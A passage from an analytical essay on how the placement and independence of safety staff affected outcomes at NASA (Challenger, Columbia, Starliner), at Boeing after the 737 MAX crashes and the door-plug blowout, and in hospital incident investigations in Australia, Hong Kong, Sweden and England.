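Safety staff sat on both the engineers' team and the Mission Management Team, but the board found that they were "largely silent". In 1986, nobody had invited safety staff to take part. Attending meetings therefore seems to give safety engineers little influence when they have no independent analysis to present and the program pays for their work.

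Later opportunities were also less valuable. After STS-112, NASA could have removed the hazard by redesigning the tank. Once Columbia was in orbit, pictures could only have started a search for a repair or a rescue, and managers had already assumed, without study, that nothing could help. The board later tested how well the wing's leading-edge panels withstood foam strikes, and wrote that in a strong safety culture, NASA's safety experts would have had the authority to run such tests themselves. That authority would have been useful years before the flight.

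### Schedule pressure and the normalization of deviance

Both investigations blamed more than the safety unit's placement. In 1986 NASA was trying to fly more often, and in 2003 it faced a deadline to launch a section of the International Space Station. John Logsdon, a member of the Columbia board, told PBS that the shuttle program's budget and workforce had each fallen by 40% during the 1990s. A program that short of time and people might override any safety unit, regardless of its place in the organization.

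The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She described a "normalization of deviance", in which people come to treat a departure from the design as normal because they have lived with it safely. Engineers see damage that the design does not allow, analyze it, find a reason to think it tolerable, and fly. After the shuttle returns, similar damage falls within their experience, and slightly worse damage looks like a small step. In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules, and nobody knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

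The Rogers Commission had also concluded that managers "came to accept" the seal damage as "unavoidable and an acceptable flight risk", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1986). Vaughan advised the Columbia board, which wrote that foam strikes had become "normalized" to the point that managers saw them as a maintenance issue.

On Vaughan's account, a safety engineer who attends the same meetings and reads the same analyses as the project's engineers will probably come to share their belief. This could explain why safety staff stayed silent in 2003, even if no boss pressured them. A unit farther from the project might be less likely to adopt that belief, but only if it could see the raw data, because reports became shorter and simpler as they moved up NASA's hierarchy.

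These explanations can all be true. The Columbia board thought that the safety staff's dependence on the program for resources let cost and schedule pressure influence safety discussions "easily and unintentionally". On this account, the pressure reached the safety staff through their placement in the organization. But two accidents are too few to determine how much each cause contributed.

It is also unclear from the investigations why the safety office created after the 1986 Challenger accident failed to prevent the loss of Columbia in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed", because NASA had never granted the independence that the Rogers Commission wanted. But independence may help little when everyone believes the hazard is minor. The record fits both explanations. The board's explanation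 is also hard to disprove, because investigators can find some dependence in almost any safety unit after an accident.

Accident reports are very good at showing how a failure happened. Investigators can compel people to explain who knew what and when, and at NASA they found things that no organization chart would show, such as a division chief reviewing their own work. But investigations begin only after a failure. Between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, the shuttle flew 87 times safely under much the same arrangements. Judging those arrangements would require knowing how often safety staff raised concerns before those flights and what happened when they did.

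Investigators also look back knowing what went wrong. In 2003 NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them were flying under waivers, formal permissions to depart from a requirement. NASA had to divide its attention between the foam and thousands of other warnings, although the foam looks like an obvious one now. The board was aware of hindsight bias. It heard testimony on the subject from David Woods and described its own view of the foam as coming "in hindsight".

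The board compared NASA with two Navy programs, one of them SUBSAFE, and with the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force. The corporation's engineers are involved from the design requirements through launch, free of cost and schedule pressure. The board credited their involvement with a failure rate of 2.9%, against 14.6% for commercial launches, but the Air Force and commercial companies may have flown different rockets with different budgets. The board also picked all three organizations because they had good safety records, so it could not tell whether others with the same structure had done badly.

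### The independent technical authority, from 2003 to 2026

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended changing placement and mandate together. An independent technical authority would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyze hazards across the whole vehicle and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to command the shuttle's safety staff and have its own budget.

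The board intended the authority to do more than inspect. It admired the Navy's nuclear reactor program because the engineers who set the technical requirements were also responsible for safety, rather than a separate oversight office. This is close to Leveson's position on independence.

NASA responded by giving technical authority to senior engineering, safety and medical officials, who can take a disagreement up a chain separate from the program manager's. In 2003 it also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose staff run their own tests and analyses, a capability the safety staff had lacked during Columbia's flight. According to NASA's *2025 NESC Technical Update*, the center still independently tests and assesses the agency's high-risk projects.

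An independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight, BTW Media reports. NASA flew anyway in July 2005, and the shuttle's fuel tank shed another large piece of foam. All 22 flights after Columbia's returned their crews safely, but that is too few flights to prove much about whether the shuttle had become safer. It had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would complete 22 flights safely about two times in three.

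The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, reviews NASA's safety every year. In announcing the panel's 2025 report, NASA listed technical authority among its biggest challenges, along with workforce, contracting and budgets. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), the panel said technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programs, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders. The panel worried about departing staff, changing leaders and uncertain budgets. SpaceQ reports that cuts will leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960. NASA also now buys flights on spacecraft that companies design and own, and the panel found that fixed-price contracts had reduced the agency's technical oversight.

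In June 2024, several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the space station. NASA did not declare a mishap at the time. A declaration would have put the safety office in charge of the investigation, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said that without one it was unclear for far too long who was responsible for the risk and who could make decisions. The Columbia board had wanted to take the power to decide what counts as an anomaly away from the program, but NASA's rules left part of that judgment to senior leaders.

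In February 2026 NASA reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category (NASASpaceflight, 2026). Investigators appointed by NASA found that the agency's wish to have two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden technical concerns, according to Aerospace America. Still, NASA had flown the capsule home empty and brought the astronauts back on another spacecraft, a more cautious choice than its managers made in 2003.

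NASA's safety panel now intervenes earlier than it did in the 1980s, when the Rogers Commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the booster joint. The panel's 2025 report asked NASA to reconsider the objectives and design of Artemis III, then planned as a Moon landing. Administrator Jared Isaacman has since turned that mission into a docking rehearsal in Earth orbit. In October 2026 the panel said it would ask NASA to rethink Artemis IV, now the first planned landing, in the same way, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). NASA requires only one landing test without a crew, and that test need not show that the lander can return to lunar orbit. The panel can only advise Isaacman, who makes the decision and wants astronauts on the Moon before January 2029.

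## Boeing before and after it moved its safety staff

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Over the next three years Boeing changed who its engineers and safety staff reported to, and in 2023 a panel of outside experts began a year-long review that covered the new arrangement. The panel could ask people how the safety organization treated them day to day because, unlike NASA's investigators after the loss of a shuttle, it did not have a particular accident to explain.

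### What the rules require

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, expects aviation companies to run a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding hazards, judging the risks and checking that the remedies work. ICAO's standards call for an accountable executive, who answers for the system, and a safety manager, who runs it. But in its *Safety Management Manual*, ICAO calls safety culture "arguably the single most important influence on the management of safety" and warns that a company can meet every requirement and still underperform. The passage appears in *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the expert panel's 2024 report on Boeing to the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

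American rules leave companies a lot of freedom over where to place safety staff. Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, printed in eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, requires an accountable executive who has final authority over the company's certified operations and controls their money and staff. That executive must appoint enough managers to coordinate the safety system, help identify hazards and monitor the controls. These managers must regularly tell the executive how the system is performing, but Part 5 does not specify who sets their pay or whether they may work for the head of design. Section 119.65 of the same regulations requires large airlines to employ a full-time director of safety, as well as directors of operations and maintenance, but it lets the airline choose the safety director's boss.

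Part 5 is more definite about the mandate. A company must look for hazards whenever it introduces a new system or revises an old one, so a manufacturer has to start at the design stage. The company must also specify which levels of management can accept a risk, though it may choose the same managers who would have to pay for removing it.

When Part 5 was introduced in 2015, it covered only airlines. In 2024 the FAA extended it to aircraft manufacturers, among others, and gave existing manufacturers until May 28, 2027 to put a safety management system in place. In 2009 Boeing had told the FAA that the benefits to its own safety and compliance were "expected to be small" and that adoption should ideally be voluntary. It promised to introduce a system in a 2015 settlement with the FAA, and in 2020 the FAA accepted the one in Boeing's airliner business. Boeing reorganized before Part 5 applied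 to it.

### Employees who approve work for the regulator

The FAA lets aircraft makers do some of its checking. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), Boeing employees known as unit members approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing has had this authority since 2009 and has more than 1,000 unit members. When they act for the FAA, the law requires them to act independently of Boeing, and Boeing must make sure that nobody interferes. Their mandate lets them withhold approvals that Boeing wants, but Boeing pays them and they report within the company.

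In 2020 the House transportation committee published its investigation of the 737 MAX. Critics in Congress said Boeing managers had put undue pressure on employees to approve work done for the FAA, according to *Boeing safety ‘disconnect’ ripped in scathing report* (Koenig, 2024). In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that Boeing's ODA process and structure did not ensure that unit members were "adequately independent", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*. Boeing's staff had reported similar problems in a 2019 internal survey, in which 40.1% of respondents said they had encountered interference, or thought they had, and 37.1% worried about retaliation, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*.

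Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020) reports the FAA's allegations that Boeing managers harassed people to make them inspect faster and threatened to replace them. The FAA also alleged that when one highly qualified unit manager reported undue pressure, Boeing retaliated by refusing to interview that manager for a promotion. The complaint also covered placement, saying Boeing had failed to ensure that the program's administrators were in a position to represent the FAA effectively.

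A check can fail for reasons other than pressure to approve. The two crashes involved a poorly designed flight-control system. A unit member under no pressure would still have had to learn that the system was dangerous before refusing to approve it, and independence does not provide that knowledge.

### What Boeing moved from 2019 to 2022

The FAA panel's timeline puts the main changes in this order:

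- **2019:** A committee of Boeing's board spent April to August reviewing how the company designed airplanes. On its advice, Boeing put all its engineers under the Chief Engineer, who reported directly to the chief executive. It also created a Product and Services Safety organization, whose leader answered both to the Chief Engineer and to a new permanent board committee, the Aerospace Safety Committee.
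- **2020:** The board gave itself the power to take back bonuses from executives who broke safety rules or negligently supervised someone who did.
- **2021:** Boeing created the post of Chief Aerospace Safety Officer, who reported to the Chief Engineer. It separated the staff who run the ODA program, and its airplane safety staff, from the design engineers and the business units. It also introduced technical design reviews, in which experts question a design early on.
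- **2022:** Boeing set up an ombudsperson for unit members, a neutral adviser to whom they could bring concerns about their work. Boeing (2022) placed the ombudsperson under the Chief Aerospace Safety Officer.

The 2019 change is close to what Leveson recommends. It gave engineers a reporting line to the top of the company that bypassed the business units, which are responsible for cost and schedule, and it kept safety within engineering. It also resembles the technical authority that NASA set up after the loss of Columbia. In 2021 Boeing went further and separated its safety staff from the design engineers too, although both groups were still under the Chief Engineer.

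Boeing made many other changes in the same years. It split the posts of chairman and chief executive, opened a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up, and began training its whole workforce in the safety management system. Regulators had also grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which must have made people at every level take safety more seriously. If safety work improved afterward, any of these could be the reason.

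### What the expert panel found

Congress ordered the review in a 2020 law. The panel, which included specialists from NASA and the FAA, conducted more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each. Most interviewees worked for Boeing, from line workers to a board member, and others worked for the FAA. The panel also read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analyzed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions.

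These methods are good for learning how an arrangement works but poor for measuring how much difference it made. The panel had no comparable interviews from before 2019, and it often reports that "some" people described a problem but doesn't give a number. Some interviewees also said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand.

The panel concluded that restructuring the ODA unit's management had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still punish unit members through salary decisions and furlough ranking, which affects who loses work in a downturn. The supervisors who controlled the pay and careers of engineers in the unit also took part in the yearly audit of how well those engineers performed their FAA duties. Some unit members described changes to their assignments that they hadn't requested, or a change in how their leaders treated them.

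About two years after Boeing announced the separation, some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. None of the procedures that the panel reviewed explained how to work under the new structure, and the documents still described the old one. Boeing's organization charts would have shown a new reporting line that these engineers did not yet follow in practice.

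The separation also made it harder for unit members and other engineers to talk to each other, a problem Woods expects when a safety unit gains independence and loses involvement. Both groups told the panel that they hesitated to discuss compliance with each other, and some said that a contentious discussion could look like interference. In parts of the company, staff could not share information openly with the engineering unit members while a design was in progress. The panel thought this might be hampering the engineering. The separation was meant to protect unit members' judgment at the release gate, but it may have kept designers from using that judgment at the design stage, when changes are easiest. The panel advised Boeing to make clear that unit members can mentor designers without compromising anyone's independence. It did not estimate how often the hesitation had harmed a design.

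The separate safety offices also missed information because many employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to report hazards to their own managers. Managers did not consistently enter these reports in the safety management system, so a serious concern might go no further than the first manager who heard it. Managers could also end up investigating reports from within their own chain of command.

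When the panel asked for metrics showing whether the ODA changes were working, Boeing provided none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring their effect. The panel also looked at how executives' pay was tied to safety, which Perrow would have considered more important than the organization chart. Product safety accounted for about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022. Their long-term awards required them to complete training in the safety management system, but training counts as a weak action on the hospital action hierarchy.

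The mandate also had a gap. Boeing had detailed procedures for using the safety management system to evaluate product decisions, but none for determining which business decisions affect safety or how to evaluate them. Its managers could close an office, break up a team or cut experienced staff without anyone having to ask what hazards this might create. Such decisions had already done considerable damage to one of Boeing's best safety groups.

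### How human factors lost its influence

The Boeing human factors specialists whom Perrow described worked closely together in the Seattle area, alongside pilots, engineers and product support staff. The FAA panel calls their flight-deck work of that time the "gold standard". It found that administrative decisions later eroded their influence, including decisions to reorganize, decentralize, downsize and move the company's headquarters.

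This did not require a change to the specialists' mandate. Perrow had warned against assigning them one by one to design teams, and Boeing's decentralization seems to have had much the same effect as doing so. A company that loses these specialists may not notice for years, because its next airplane will still go through all the other reviews.

The panel did not investigate the 737 MAX crashes or connect them with this decline, although the 2020 law that created the panel also required the FAA to increase its oversight of human factors. The panel's source for the good years is Perrow's own 1983 article, so the case is not fully independent support for Perrow's theory. The report gives no dates or staff numbers for the decline, and downsizing alone might explain much of it.

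Boeing's pilots had a similar problem. Interviewees told the panel that pilots' views did not consistently reach the highest-level decision meetings, where pilots had no seat. Whether anyone listened could depend on who the executives were. The panel found no written procedure guaranteeing that a pilot's safety concern would be properly answered regardless of who was in charge. It recommended creating one and giving the company's top pilot more authority.

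Senior leaders told the panel that they intended to make human factors a separate, formal discipline with high priority. According to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025), the company had hired a chief engineer for human factors and was continuing to build its expertise.

### A hazard from the factory

On January 5, 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Koenig reported that bolts that helped hold it in place were missing after repairs at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for lapses in how it built airplanes and oversaw safety, and the FAA for ineffective inspections and audits (Michigan Public, 2025).

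The hazard came from the factory floor, but Boeing had built its new safety organization inside engineering. The Chief Aerospace Safety Officer worked there, and most of the reforms since 2019 had concerned engineers and the people who certify their work. Boeing has since said it learned from the accident to extend the safety management system "far beyond our engineering function" into production and the supply chain.

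One explanation is that a safety office in engineering mostly looks for engineering hazards. Another is that Boeing was responding each time to its latest accident. It strengthened design checks after the MAX crashes, which arose from the plane's design, and turned to production after a production error caused the door plug to come off. Both explanations predict the same sequence of events, and when a company reorganizes mainly after accidents, outsiders have little chance to determine which is right.

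Boeing's newer Design Build Safety program at least connects the factory with the designers. Engineers and production staff choose a critical part, such as the horizontal stabilizer, and check whether the build plan matches the engineering requirements. They then watch workers install the part, note where a defect could arise, and can recommend extra controls or a design change. Boeing completed more than 20 of these reviews in a year, though the number of designs it changed as a result would be a better measure of their value. In January 2025, its internal auditors also began unannounced product audits at five sites.

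Parts of the factory system had even less separation than the ODA unit. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) found that Boeing let some production staff in the Puget Sound area and Salt Lake City inspect their own work. The FAA acknowledged to the subcommittee that this appeared to be an inherent conflict of interest.

Unit members also continued to face pressure in the factory. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, a unit member had determined that a 737 MAX did not comply with the applicable standards, and a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed the member to sign off on it anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. This happened at least two years into the reorganization. The new reporting line protects unit members from their former managers,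 but it does less to protect them from colleagues trying to meet a delivery schedule. Boeing has since paid the fine without announcing it, according to *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026).

### Whether the pressure has eased

Boeing has one series of figures on interference. In May 2022 an outside company surveyed Boeing's unit members, and 13.9% of respondents said they had perceived interference. Boeing reports that this share fell to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. The 2019 figure was 40.1%, which would make the improvement since the crashes very large, but Aviation Week advises caution in comparing the 2022 survey with earlier ones. Concern about retaliation also fell, from 37.1% in 2019 to 24.1% in 2022. Nearly half of respondents in 2022 thought interference was becoming less of a problem.

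An FAA survey that ran from May to July 2021, after the first round of changes, was less encouraging. Of the Boeing employees who took part, 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. This figure doesn't contradict Boeing's, because the FAA asked about something broader than interference in the past year.

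It is hard to credit the new reporting line with the whole improvement, because most of the decline came before 2024. Boeing describes that year as the first full one in which unit members reported independently to leaders of the engineering disciplines, outside the airplane programs. The decline may owe more to regulators' attention, training, or managers' fear of being named in the next FAA complaint.

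The percentages also represent fairly few people. Boeing sent the 2024 survey to just over 900 employees and 67% responded, so 8.9% amounts to about 54 people. The 300 or so who did not respond may include some of those with the most to fear. The updated web edition of Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) mentions a statistically significant improvement between 2022 and 2025, with a response rate of 62%, but gives no percentage for 2025, so readers can't tell whether interference rose or fell after 2024.

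Employee reports through Speak Up rose by 220% from 2023 to 2024 and had nearly quadrupled by 2025. Boeing interprets this as growing trust, and it has removed one reason for distrust by no longer assigning reports to the reporting employee's direct manager. But most of the growth came in the year after the door plug accident, when, according to Woods's theory, staff would be bolder and managers more patient anyway. Continued reporting after the accident has faded from memory would be stronger evidence of trust.

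These figures measure how free unit members feel to do the job, not whether they now find more hazards or find them earlier. A member who feels free can still see a design too late to change it.

### Boeing's safety office in 2026

The FAA announced in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it had accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, and it is tracking the completion of each one. The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce an action plan instead of the six months the panel had suggested, according to *Cantwell Opening Remarks at Hearing with FAA’s Independent Expert Panel*. Boeing says each of its actions is complete or substantially underway.

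Boeing's first Chief Aerospace Safety Officer initially reported to the Chief Engineer. Don Ruhmann, who took the job in March 2025, reports to the chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, and sits on the company's executive council, according to FlightGlobal. Ruhmann is also accountable to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee. The office now has the kind of direct reporting line to the top of the company that Hopkins favors.

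The office still does a lot of engineering. In Aerospace America's *Don Ruhmann, Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer*, Ruhmann describes a team of just over 1,200 people that includes all the engineers who lead the safety assessments for certifying an airplane. He wants them involved while a new technology is still maturing, because new technologies fail in new ways and redesigning something already in production is expensive. The office thus tries to be independent of the airplane programs while taking part in their work. Because it produces many of the analyses on which a certification depends, the unit members and the FAA, rather than the office, have to check them.

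Ruhmann's career shows the tradeoff between independence and knowledge. He previously led the design and certification work for the newest versions of the 737 MAX and for the 777-9, a large airliner still awaiting certification when he gave the interview. His office now leads the safety analysis for the 777-9. He probably knows the airplane as well as anyone who could have taken the job, but he is also responsible for judging choices he oversaw.

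In March 2026 Boeing combined the office of its functional chief engineers, who lead the engineering disciplines, with its technology development teams under a new chief technology officer, so that engineers would work more closely with innovators (Boeing, 2026). Unit members report to leaders of the engineering disciplines, so the merger may bring their supervisors closer to the people developing new products, two groups Boeing was trying to move apart in 2021.

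The FAA has meanwhile been returning authority to Boeing. In September 2025 it let Boeing's unit members resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 airplanes, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) let unit members issue them for all airplanes of both types, citing eight months of consistent production quality. The FAA has kept more of the design work. When it approved the MAX-7, the smallest 737 MAX, in August after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety and human factors.

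The FAA's checking may be weaker than this suggests. In *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the Transportation Department's inspector general judged those processes ineffective. In November 2026, the inspector general opened another audit of the FAA's oversight of aircraft makers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

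Boeing was also planning layoffs that month. Australian Aviation's *Boeing silent on additional layoffs as watchdog launches new probe* (2026) reports that the company had announced a target of 5% and, according to representatives of the engineers' union, refused to rule out going further. Job cuts raise two of the panel's 2024 concerns again. Managers could use them to punish a unit member for an unwelcome decision, and in 2024 Boeing had no procedure for reviewing such business decisions for safety.

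## What hospital safety investigations recommend

Unlike Boeing's surveys, which measure how free safety staff feel to object, hospital records show what changes staff propose. When a patient suffers serious harm, hospital staff investigate and write recommendations for preventing a recurrence. Researchers have graded thousands of these recommendations using the VA's action hierarchy, which ranks remedies from strong to weak. The investigators start at the response stage, after the harm, but they can still recommend changing a machine, a building or a computer system. The share of strong recommendations is therefore a rough measure of how often safety work that starts late leads to proposals for design changes.

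### Strong recommendations are rare

Bowditch and colleagues randomly sampled 100 investigations from each of three Australian states, all from 2022 and 2023 and all into incidents with the highest harm rating. The reports contained 1,006 recommendations. The researchers could grade each part of a recommendation separately if it combined, for example, a new form with a training session, so there were 1,314 grades in total. Of these, 82 (6%) were strong, 665 (51%) medium and 560 (43%) weak. The other seven were for text that didn't fit the scale.

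A fifth of the investigations produced at least one strong recommendation, while 14% produced no recommendations. One strong recommendation was to alter an electronic record form so that only a doctor of registrar rank or above could authorize changes to the criteria for calling the emergency team. A typical weak one was to share what the hospital had learned with the relevant department.

The contributing factors that the investigators identified help explain these results. Almost half concerned the people involved (for example, a team's communication or a nurse's decision), and only 19% concerned the organization. In 32 of the 300 reports, all the factors concerned the people involved.

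The recommendations from Hong Kong were weaker still. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) covers all 214 reports on serious incidents in the territory's 43 public hospitals and institutes over two years. Two reviewers graded each recommendation independently, and a third settled disagreements. Of 760 recommendations, they rated 18 strong, 116 medium and 626 weak. Training and education, which included counseling staff, made up 61% of all recommendations.

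*Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) pooled 4,579 recommendations from studies in five countries and Hong Kong. The reviewers could not place 1,317 of these on the hierarchy, often because the wording was too vague. One Brazilian hospital had recorded "provide counseling" 280 times. Of the other 3,262, 223 (about 7%) were strong. The pooled studies include the Hong Kong study, so the review does not independently confirm its findings. Leaving that study out would raise the strong share to about 8%.

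| Study | What it graded | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowditch and colleagues | 1,314 grades, Australia | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Kwok and colleagues | 760 recommendations, Hong Kong | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Lea and colleagues | 3,262 recommendations, several countries | 7% | 28% | 65% |

The share of actions rated weak varies a lot, partly because researchers classify actions differently. Under the usual version of the hierarchy, improving an existing policy is a medium action and writing a new one is a weak action. Lea and colleagues counted 676 new policies, procedures and memos as weak. If they had rated those medium, the weak share would have dropped from 65% to 44%, almost the same as in Australia.

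The Hong Kong reviewers made another judgment call when they rated "additional study" as weak, because a planned study changes nothing yet, although it might later lead to a strong action. This rating makes little difference, since removing all 104 of these recommendations would still leave 80% of the rest weak. The mix of cases may matter more. Medication errors made up 64% of the Hong Kong incidents and 6% of the Australian ones, and a panel investigating a wrong dose may be quick to suggest retraining whoever gave it.

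Even if each of the 82 strong grades in Australia belonged to a different recommendation, only 8% of recommendations would contain a strong measure. The strong category also includes more than design changes. In the review by Lea and colleagues, a fifth of the strong actions were "tangible involvement by leadership", which may leave the equipment and the ward unchanged.

None of the studies that Lea and colleagues reviewed fully reported whether similar incidents happened again. In one study of American intensive care units, local managers said that 84% of the actions they had carried out made things better or much better. The managers were judging their own changes, so their ratings are a poor substitute for a count of later incidents.

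### A Swedish hospital with two kinds of commissioner

These studies do not compare hospitals by whom their investigators answer to. *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2014) comes closest to testing the effect of placement. It examines a university hospital in southern Sweden where the chief medical officer commissioned nearly all the investigations in one part, and the heads of the clinical departments did so in the other. Whoever commissioned an investigation set its terms, received its recommendations and was responsible for following them up.

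The researchers took 55 investigations from 2008 to 2010, all of which involved the department of anesthesia and intensive care. In 2012 they interviewed the commissioners, or their successors, and asked what had happened to each of 254 recommendations. They counted any action that staff had started or completed:

- **Commissioned by the chief medical officer:** 55 of 128 recommendations, or 43%.
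- **Commissioned by a head of department:** 58 of 126, or 46%.

The gap between the department heads and the chief medical officer is three percentage points in the department heads' favor. Wrigstad and colleagues ran no statistical tests, but a standard calculation gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the true difference could be as large as 15 points in favor of the department heads or 9 points in favor of the chief medical officer. That range is too narrow because it treats the recommendations as independent. They came in batches of about five per investigation, and a manager who ignored one recommendation in a report may well have ignored the rest. The study therefore rules out a huge effect of the commissioner's position, but not a moderate one.

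Missing information adds to the doubt. The hospital had no proper system for recording what it did about recommendations, so the researchers had to rely on what managers remembered or could find out. Nobody knew whether anything had been done about 56 recommendations, which is about as many as the actions counted for either kind of commissioner.

Under the Swedish system, the chief medical officer had neither formal legal authority over the hospital's safety nor responsibility for it. BP's safety vice president was in much the same position before the Texas City explosion. One manager told the researchers that handing a case involving several departments to the chief medical officer "often has a tendency to come to nothing". A senior officer with a budget and the power to give orders might have done better, but this hospital did not have one.

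No one assigned the two arrangements at random, so the two parts of the hospital may have differed in their patients, their managers or the difficulty of what investigators asked them to do. The comparison also covers only one hospital.

Wrigstad and colleagues also sorted the recommendations by how far their effects had to reach:

| Who had to act | Recommendations with action | Share |
|---|---|---|
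| The department alone | 82 of 175 | 47% |
| Another department or hospital management as well | 30 of 72 | 42% |
| Someone outside the hospital, such as an authority or drug company | 1 of 7 | 14% |

They concluded that recommendations are more likely to lead to action when they are "close in space", noting that 73% of the actions took place within a single department. But 69% of the recommendations also concerned a single department, so the 73% mostly reflects what the investigators proposed. Recommendations that needed help from a second department led to action only slightly less often. Those that reached outside the hospital did so much less often, though there were only seven, too few to give a reliable rate.

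Fewer than 3% of the recommendations called for action by anyone outside the hospital, such as the makers of drugs and equipment. The study compares commissioners only on whether their recommendations led to action. It does not break down the levels of the recommendations by commissioner, so it can't show whether the chief medical officer's investigations led to recommendations beyond the department more often than the others did. That comparison would be a good test of whether placement affects which risks a unit addresses.

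A change of manager seems to have mattered more than the manager's position. The posts and reporting lines stayed the same, but the hospital had replaced the chief medical officer by the time of the interviews. The new officer had been involved in only 3 of the 29 investigations that the previous one had commissioned, and new department heads had been involved in 6 of 41 cases. Because successors knew little about old investigations and did little more about them, Wrigstad and colleagues describe a need to be "close in time".

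Counting recommendations also misses changes that staff make on their own. In 19 of 50 cases, the incident led to action that the investigators had not recommended. One group of doctors started a regular training course for colleagues elsewhere and thought it had helped. The main comparison would not show any difference in how quickly department heads and a chief medical officer make such changes.

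### England's national investigator

A hospital can stop buying a badly designed monitor, but it cannot redesign the monitor or rewrite a national standard. England set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch in 2016 to deal with hazards that no single hospital can fix. Its first chief investigator, Keith Conradi, had led Britain's air accident investigators. The branch became the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) in October 2023, a public agency separate from the hospitals, regulators and policymakers it examines. HSSIB's *Our Board* describes it as an independent body of the health department with its own board.

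HSSIB investigates to learn and does not assign blame. Its investigators can enter premises and demand documents, and a legal protection known as "safe space" covers what witnesses tell them. HSSIB sends almost all its recommendations to national organizations because they can correct problems across the whole system, but it cannot make them comply.

Independence and national reach do not seem to be enough to make the national investigator's recommendations much stronger than a hospital's. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) graded 39 recommendations that the investigator's predecessor published in 2021 and 2022, and rated 36 weak, three medium and none strong. (The paper reports a sample of 22 reports, but the 11 listed in its table account for all 39 recommendations.) All three recommendations from an investigation into equipment for monitoring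 babies' heart rates in the womb were weak, even though a design change might seem the obvious remedy. Across the reports, investigators tended to ask national bodies to "assess", "consider" or "review and update" something, and rarely said who should do it or with what money.

The action hierarchy may underrate a national body's recommendations. If investigators ask a regulator to revise its equipment standard, the request counts as a weak policy measure, even if the new standard later forces manufacturers to redesign their machines. Peerally and colleagues accept that national recommendations may appropriately focus on policy and training and leave stronger action to local organizations. However, their interviews suggest that such action does not follow easily.

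Researchers spoke to 12 investigators at England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) and 11 senior people at organizations that receive its recommendations. The investigators consulted recipients while drafting, hoping that recommendations would not surprise them. Some then weakened their proposals because recipients called them "unachievable". One recipient said the investigators had not made a business case or worked out what the problem cost, and felt that consultation could come a little late to influence a report. Several bodies issue safety recommendations in England, and one recipient said, "we're drowning in it".

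Peerally and colleagues see a paradox in HSSIB's separation from the health service, which makes it credible but also keeps investigators away from the practical constraints that determine whether anyone acts on their recommendations. Woods predicted much the same problem for any safety organization whose independence reduces its involvement.

HSSIB's history offers only a limited before-and-after test of whether reporting lines matter. Its predecessor answered to NHS England, which then ran the health service and received most of the recommendations. In Patient Safety Learning's *Why healthcare needs to operate as a safety management system*, Conradi said this reporting line did not affect how the investigators worked, though some hospital staff had worried that what they told investigators would get back to NHS England. Conradi is a former chief of the organization, and so not a neutral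 judge of its independence. Conradi expected more from the new legal powers, including the power to demand a reply to recommendations.

Peerally and colleagues graded only recommendations made before the 2023 change. Researchers could now grade later ones in the same way. If those turned out stronger, the new reporting line, the new powers or both could be the reason, but it would be hard to tell which because the two changes happened together.

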